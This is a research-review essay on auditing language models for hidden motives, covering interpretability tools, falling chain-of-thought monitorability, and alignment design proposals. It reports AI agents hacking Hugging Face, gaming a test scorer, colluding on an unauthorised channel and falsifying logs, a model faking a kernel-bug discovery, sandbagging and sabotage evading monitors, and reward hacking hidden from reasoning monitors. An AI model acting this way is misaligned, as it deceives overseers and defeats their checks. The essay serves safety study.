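The lens has also been useful on a model without a planted motive. After failing to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, Opus 4.6 decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The readouts showed "panic" when the model changed its plan, and "fake" before it had written anything about deception.

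### Why a clean reading proves little

Researchers can investigate a suspicious reading. The references to Russian, for example, led them to look for a particular mistake in the training data, which they found. A clean reading gives them no such lead, and it may mean only that the tool missed something.

Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden motive, that an audit finds it 15% of the time, and that 1% of harmless models set off a false alarm. After an alarm, the probability of a hidden motive is

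0.1 × 0.15 / (0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 63%

After a clean audit, it falls only from 10% to 8.7%. Repeating the audit won't help with a motive that the tool can't detect.

What researchers find also depends on which layer and tokens they examine. In the auditing game, the autoencoder worked on activations from just before the middle of the model. When the researchers trained others on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them. Describing every activation takes a lot of computation, because each description is about 500 tokens long. A transcript of 100,000 tokens would need 50 million tokens of description for one layer. If a revealing thought occupied 20 tokens out of 5,000, a random sample of 50 tokens would have an 18% chance of including any of them.

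Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, although other methods can detect it. The Jacobian lens may also miss well-practised misbehaviour. If developers trained against what the tools found, a clean reading would be even weaker evidence that a model has no hidden motives, for the reason Yudkowsky gave.

### From planted motives to natural ones

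A motive planted in a model deliberately may be unusually easy to find. The researchers trained one model so heavily on a single theme that traces of it appeared when the model did arithmetic. A motive that arose by accident might be weaker, or present only in the situations where it mattered.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent searched ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function could return. The names of the function's two inputs caused the mistake, which occurred in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min" but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

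Another agent then had to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some trials it could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted faults. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

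Claude Opus 4.8, the agent making the predictions, is much more capable than the models it was studying, so it may have been able to work out from the text most of what the activations could add. The tools might help more when the model being studied is as capable as its auditor, which is the case that worries people most.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar weakness without comparing against a stronger model's predictions. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, then marked a wrong answer on the last one. When the model got that question wrong, they tried to tell from a description of its activations whether the mark had influenced it. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

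That would be a serious limitation for finding motives, because a claim that a model is hiding a goal is partly a claim about what it would do if nobody were watching. On the evidence so far, these tools are good at suggesting what a model has in mind, but much worse at showing how that affects its behavior. Even so, the descriptions did lead to the cause of the language switching in Opus 4.6, a fault that arose naturally.

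### As models write less of their reasoning down

Auditors have relied heavily on chains of thought, which are becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, helps explain why the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed.

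OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The findings therefore mainly concern what the model can do. But if a later model were inclined to hide something, its written reasoning would be weaker evidence than Sol's. Forkast reports that the model's control over its reasoning rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the decline in monitorability holds across most output lengths.

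This is partly because models need less written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Astra can do much more than Sol without any written reasoning, and Lindsey's account of Anthropic's priorities reports the same change in Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Forkast, Astra also uses recurrent depth, which means it runs some of the same layers several times before producing a word, so it can take more reasoning steps without writing them down.

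The tools for reading activations may therefore have more to find, since intermediate steps that a model doesn't write down probably stay in its activations. But those steps are harder to check without a written version to compare them with. Astra's repeated layers could also produce several activations where an ordinary transformer produces one, so reading only one might miss a thought that appears in another.

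Unspoken awareness of tests also remains common. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of test sessions, Mythos Preview internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 calls the rates of such awareness significant. It also reports that when the model acts recklessly to achieve a user's goals, its internals indicate awareness that it is crossing a line. This helps identify the motive, since the same action could have come from a misunderstanding.

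### The July 2026 incident

During internal cybersecurity work in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

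In their account, about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, used a message board that nobody had authorised. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make its automatic scorer accept the cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the motive for the hack seems to have been to understand how this scorer worked.

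The investigators could reconstruct this because the agents wrote so much down. One agent refused to take part, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes its reasoning, in which it called another agent's activity malicious. The failure to stop the agents in time was a bigger problem in this case than any concealment of their thinking. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the incident.

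However, the written record had serious gaps. The agents had tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. Outsiders have even less evidence, because OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains. One reader of METR's report also criticised the restrictive terms OpenAI had set for the investigators' access.

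Activations could help settle whether an agent knew it was doing wrong, but they wouldn't easily make up for a false transcript. Researchers usually obtain activations after an event by rerunning the model on the transcript. If the transcript is false, they get the activations of a model reading a forgery, not those of the agent that acted. They would need a trustworthy copy of the transcript, or activations saved at the time.

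OpenAI's response relies largely on models' written reasoning. Its plan includes monitoring chains of thought more closely, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this had already begun by late August. Eight days after METR published its findings, OpenAI released Astra and acknowledged that people would also need ways to audit models without relying on what the models write.

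## What each view implies for how AI should be built

The tools for exposing hidden motives have to work on whatever structure training produces. Developers could instead choose, from the start, a structure that people can read or redirect. Researchers' proposals depend on what they expect a mind to contain. Ruthenis, who considers the world model the most readable part, wants to build only that part. Others would train tidier networks or write more of the system by hand, while the pessimists oppose building powerful AI until people understand it much better.

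### A world model without an agent

In 2023, Ruthenis suggested extracting the world model from a trained system and giving it a new decision-maker. *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building a world model from scratch, without goals. People would use its knowledge to get out of danger, and that knowledge might include the biology for making adults more intelligent or a complete method for understanding neural networks. Ruthenis doubts that anyone will solve alignment in time and hopes to avoid building an agent at all. Anyone who later wanted an agent could add a planner and write its goal using concepts that people had already read in the world model.

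The plan relies on a strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis. People understand complicated things in pieces, such as a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind. Ruthenis infers that the world itself has this structure, and expects the shortest complete description of a large body of data to have it too, because stating a shared fact once takes less space than repeating it. The quantity to minimise is

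total length = length of the model + length of the data, given the model

and Ruthenis would measure it in a language people can read, such as Python. Suppose someone has recorded how far a ball falls in various times. The formula 4.9*t**2 takes 8 characters, or 64 bits. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each takes 16,000 bits, so the formula wins. If the best description needed concepts that people don't have, it would first have to define them in Python, and Ruthenis expects the cheapest definitions to be chains of simple steps.

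But a network that takes 16,000 bits to describe still shortens the total description if it saves one bit on each of a million observations that no short formula explains. So the shortest description will be readable only if the world is as simple as Ruthenis believes.

Earlier attempts to build AI from readable symbols mostly disappointed. Ruthenis thinks they failed because it is very hard to reach a good symbolic structure through small improvements. The process that finds the structure could therefore be as messy as necessary, as long as its output was readable. Designing that process is still an unsolved problem, because the system would have to learn concepts from examples but couldn't pick out suitable examples in raw data without already having some concepts. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to sort the data, and optimistically expected the whole project to take three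 to five years.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that a good world model needs an agent to build it. He argued that someone could study wrinkles in shirts endlessly, and that only a system that wants something has a reason to study one thing rather than another. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data and decide which concepts to combine. This seems workable for a limited subject such as cell biology, but it would leave people with much of the hardest work in inventing a new theory of alignment.

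Another reader cited a theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is complex too, but people can use it because they need only a little of it at a time.

The most practical danger is that someone else would add the agent. One reader noted that developers quickly turned transformers, which began as language models, into agents. Ruthenis would share the most dangerous ideas only with trusted people, but the reader expected that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would have said something similar when they started.

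### Networks with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI's Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. Tracing an answer back through three steps would mean checking a billion paths if each part took input from 1,000 others, but only 125 if each took input from five. The method assumes that ordinary networks are much more tangled than their tasks require.

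On simple tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers ablated only the circuit for a task, a tiny fraction of the model, performance on that task collapsed, which shows that the model relied on that circuit. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary models already have one main job, the remaining difficulty is understanding how neurons work together, which sparse models address directly.

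*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. In an ordinary model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each. In sparse models, where most weights are zero, a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Including the zeros, which need no explanation, can make the share of explained weights misleadingly high. If 99% of the weights were zero and half of the rest had explanations, people could explain 99.5% of the model's weights but only half of the nonzero ones.

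A sparse network, in which most weights are zero, can store less than a dense network of the same size, so it has to be larger to predict text equally well. The zeros can also waste computation. If only one weight in 100 is nonzero and the hardware multiplies by every weight anyway, it does 100 times as much work as necessary.

Developers competing to build the most capable system are therefore unlikely to replace ordinary models with sparse ones. Gao and colleagues offer a way around this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. Models that combine sparse and dense layers still predict text well. Researchers might use the sparse model as a readable guide to the dense one, but two layers can produce similar results by different methods, so an explanation of one might not be true of the other.

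### Choosing what a network learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes to intervene while a network learns. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. Goodfire wants to examine what a model would learn from each example and let developers accept only part of it, an approach it calls intentional design. This approach assumes that researchers can divide a model into parts with known meanings.

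Goodfire's illustration is a text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's maths and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate these lessons, the researchers calculate for each feature

score = average over tokens of a (v · g)

where a is the feature's activation and v its direction. The gradient, g, shows how the training loss would respond to small changes in the residual stream. Suppose that at one token an arithmetic feature has an activation of 2 and a v · g of 0.3, while a pirate feature has 3 and 0.4. Their contributions are 0.6 and 1.2, so at that token the text affects pirate speech more than arithmetic.

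Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate direction from the update fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech, as in Alexander's example of the concept of cats. It says other algorithms can select among the lessons without working against training in this way. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles might inspect every update and select what to keep. For example, it might detect that examples of insecure code were also teaching the model being trained to be malicious.

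So far the techniques work on fairly simple behaviours and small circuits. They add computation to every training step, and the meanings of a model's parts can change as it learns, so labels that were right at first may become wrong. Goodfire replies that developers can benefit without complete understanding, since broad traits such as caution are already fairly easy to detect and shape. This approach suits the view that partial reading is the achievable aim. It would also suit Shah or Turner, because it shapes many tendencies at once and doesn't depend on a single goal.

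### Writing the reward function

Byrnes studies a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, one that would learn and make decisions on the same principles as the human brain. In his account, the cortex learns a world model from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain an evolved reward function. The reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and Byrnes argues that even compassion and a desire for justice ultimately come from it.

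According to Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the source code of a brain-like AGI would have a slot where programmers could put any reward function they liked. If the reward were always zero, the AI would act at random. A badly chosen reward function could produce a very capable AI that didn't care whether people lived or died.

The system would also learn value signals, which are estimates of how much reward a thought or situation will lead to. These give designers another place to intervene. They could look for the part of the world model that represents people flourishing and attach a high value to it directly. Byrnes has sketched a plan along these lines, which he calls mediocre. One difficulty is that the system would go on learning. Suppose it adjusts a value V after each experience by the rule

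new V = V + 0.1 × (reward − V)

If designers set V to 10 but the reward function gives no reward for people flourishing, V shrinks by a tenth with each experience and falls to about 1.2 after 20. The edit would last only if the reward function supported it or the designers stopped the learning.

Continual learning is also one of Byrnes's reasons for doubting that interpretability will be enough. People would have to keep pausing the system to study its changing beliefs and desires, while a less careful company would let its own system run at full speed. He also doubts that every learned habit can be described, such as the thousands of small tricks a charismatic salesperson uses. Even if each entry in the world model were understandable, there would be millions of them, and labelling five million at an hour each would take about 2,500 years of full-time work. AI systems could do most of that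 labelling, but companies would still be under pressure to skip the pauses.

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows what code to write for the reward function, as Byrnes admits. He thinks people are evidence that an answer exists, since their reward function makes most of them care about others. He wants neuroscientists to work out how human social instincts do this, and AI researchers to study what reward functions should contain instead of mainly how to maximise them. But the evidence from people is only partly reassuring, because some people are callous and no person has had the abilities of a superintelligence.

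Designers can't rely on a good upbringing to make up for a bad reward function. Byrnes compares designers to parents whose children grow up, move to a distant city and settle into whatever habits suit them there. An AI that keeps learning would also adapt to its circumstances, so its behaviour would come to depend mostly on the reward function and the real world.

### Writing the structure by hand

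A more ambitious proposal is to understand intelligence well enough to write its algorithms directly. Programmers would design the procedures that build the world model and search for plans. These procedures would stay fixed while the world model grew. The programmers would give the system one narrow but decisive task, such as creating a working digital copy of a human brain. The approach assumes that intelligence has a compact structure that people can discover. If programmers discovered it, they would know where the planner's goal is stored, as with the planner on the five-by-five grid, and could retarget the planner without searching a trained network.

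Clock arithmetic shows why hand-written code can be easier to understand than a trained network. To add five hours to nine o'clock, a programmer would write (9 + 5) % 12, which adds the hours and takes the remainder after dividing by 12, giving 2. Small networks trained on sums like this have learned to use waves, which amounts to adding angles. Nine o'clock is 270° and five hours is 150°, which add up to 420°, the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. Both methods are correct, but researchers had to work hard to discover the network's.

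However, critics point out that people already understand the algorithms that train neural networks. What those algorithms learn is hard to understand, and a hand-written program that learned about the whole world would have the same problem. It might contain millions of statements such as "entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483". Five million lines of code with a million meaningless names would be somewhat easier to study than 100 million weights, but still far from readable.

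Supporters reply that programmers could restrict the kinds of world model the learning procedure produces. They might let the system use only the concepts a task needs, so that it couldn't think about manipulating people. But manipulation is useful for many tasks. An AI told to design a better solar cell could run more experiments if it talked people into giving it more money. The same learning procedure that discovers cars in a video of a street will also discover people. Programmers could limit how many steps ahead the system plans, but they don't know how many steps a dangerous plan needs, and it might need fewer than the plan they want.

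The work could also be dangerous long before it was finished, because a theory of how to write an intelligent system would provide most of what is needed to build one. Supporters say they would keep such results secret, so they face the same problem as Ruthenis.

### Training on what monitors read

Developers who keep today's methods still have to decide whether to use their monitors in training. Many safety researchers follow a rule against this, because rewarding a model based on a monitor's readings may teach it to hide a fault instead of correcting it. Yudkowsky made this argument about detectors for bad thoughts.

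Google measured this effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. During the run, language about reward hacking (scoring well without properly doing the task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

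Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and that hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them, and the other 11 would have been silent. By the end there would be 126 hacks, about 80 mentioned and 46 silent. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a fall of about 10%, while silent hacks had roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning didn't affect the reward, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so training on the reasoning probably caused the change. Two small runs aren't enough to estimate the effect's size elsewhere, but they support the worry behind the rule.

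Some evidence also suggests that a little of this training can help. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) showed that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by reading the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model. When the researchers added such a monitor to the reward and optimised only lightly, the agents were more capable and better behaved. Heavier optimisation taught agents to hide their intentions and keep hacking. Developers may not notice when they have optimised too heavily, because by then the monitor no longer detects the hacking.

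Goodfire thinks the rule is too broad, at least for signals from inside a model. It has trained a model to make fewer false statements using a probe that detects them. The model being trained writes an answer, a frozen copy of the original model processes it, and the probe sets the reward based on the copy's activations. Because the copy never changes, the model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. Goodfire reports that this method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements from the trained model's own activations.

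This is good evidence that training on an internal signal doesn't always ruin it. But a model could learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy doesn't recognise, and a more capable model would be better at finding them. False statements are also easier to check than hidden motives, because researchers can look up a date to see whether the probe was right but have no such check on whether a model is secretly pursuing another goal.

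Goodfire also suggests using some tools for training and reserving others for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, whereas developers can examine a model slowly and thoroughly before releasing it. The separation would fail if both sets of tools missed the same problems. Goodfire acknowledges that this could happen, since many tools rely on similar assumptions about how networks represent concepts, and it wants developers to test the idea extensively before using it on a leading model.

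### Waiting for the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. A readable world model or a well-chosen reward function might be part of a solution, but they don't think people know enough to rely on either. Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about brain-like AI. He would like researchers to solve the alignment problem before doing the work that would make such systems possible.

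Byrnes also explains why waiting may still be necessary despite success with today's systems. If an AI agent misbehaves now, programmers turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. This works well and will probably keep improving products for some time. But a sufficiently good planner prepares for obstacles, as someone packs a lunch if the cafeteria may be closed. If the planner has the wrong aim, its programmers' wish to correct it is an obstacle. It might behave perfectly while they watch and also copy itself to other computers. Programmers could then no longer fix mistakes by turning the agent off and retraining it, at the point when those mistakes are most dangerous.

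The usual objection to halting development is that a careful developer who stops only lets careless ones take the lead. Byrnes raises this himself about pausing to inspect a system. It is a strong objection to one company stopping alone, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call for governments to agree on a halt binding everyone.

A more scientific objection is that the theory may depend on having powerful systems to study. The Jacobian lens, for example, came from work on capable language models, and the improved R-lens helped most on the largest model in its tests. This supports keeping existing models available to researchers more strongly than it supports building more capable models as fast as possible. Theoretical work can also continue with very little computing power. Ruthenis estimated that $40,000 would pay for a year of work on standalone world models.

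People would also have to agree on when a halt could end. Yudkowsky's demand that researchers predict an AI's thoughts suggests one condition, which they could already test by writing down what a new model will think about an unfamiliar problem, then running the model and checking its activations. Even if the predictions were correct, the model might behave differently once it was powerful enough to resist correction, so the pessimists would also want a theory explaining why its aims would stay the same.
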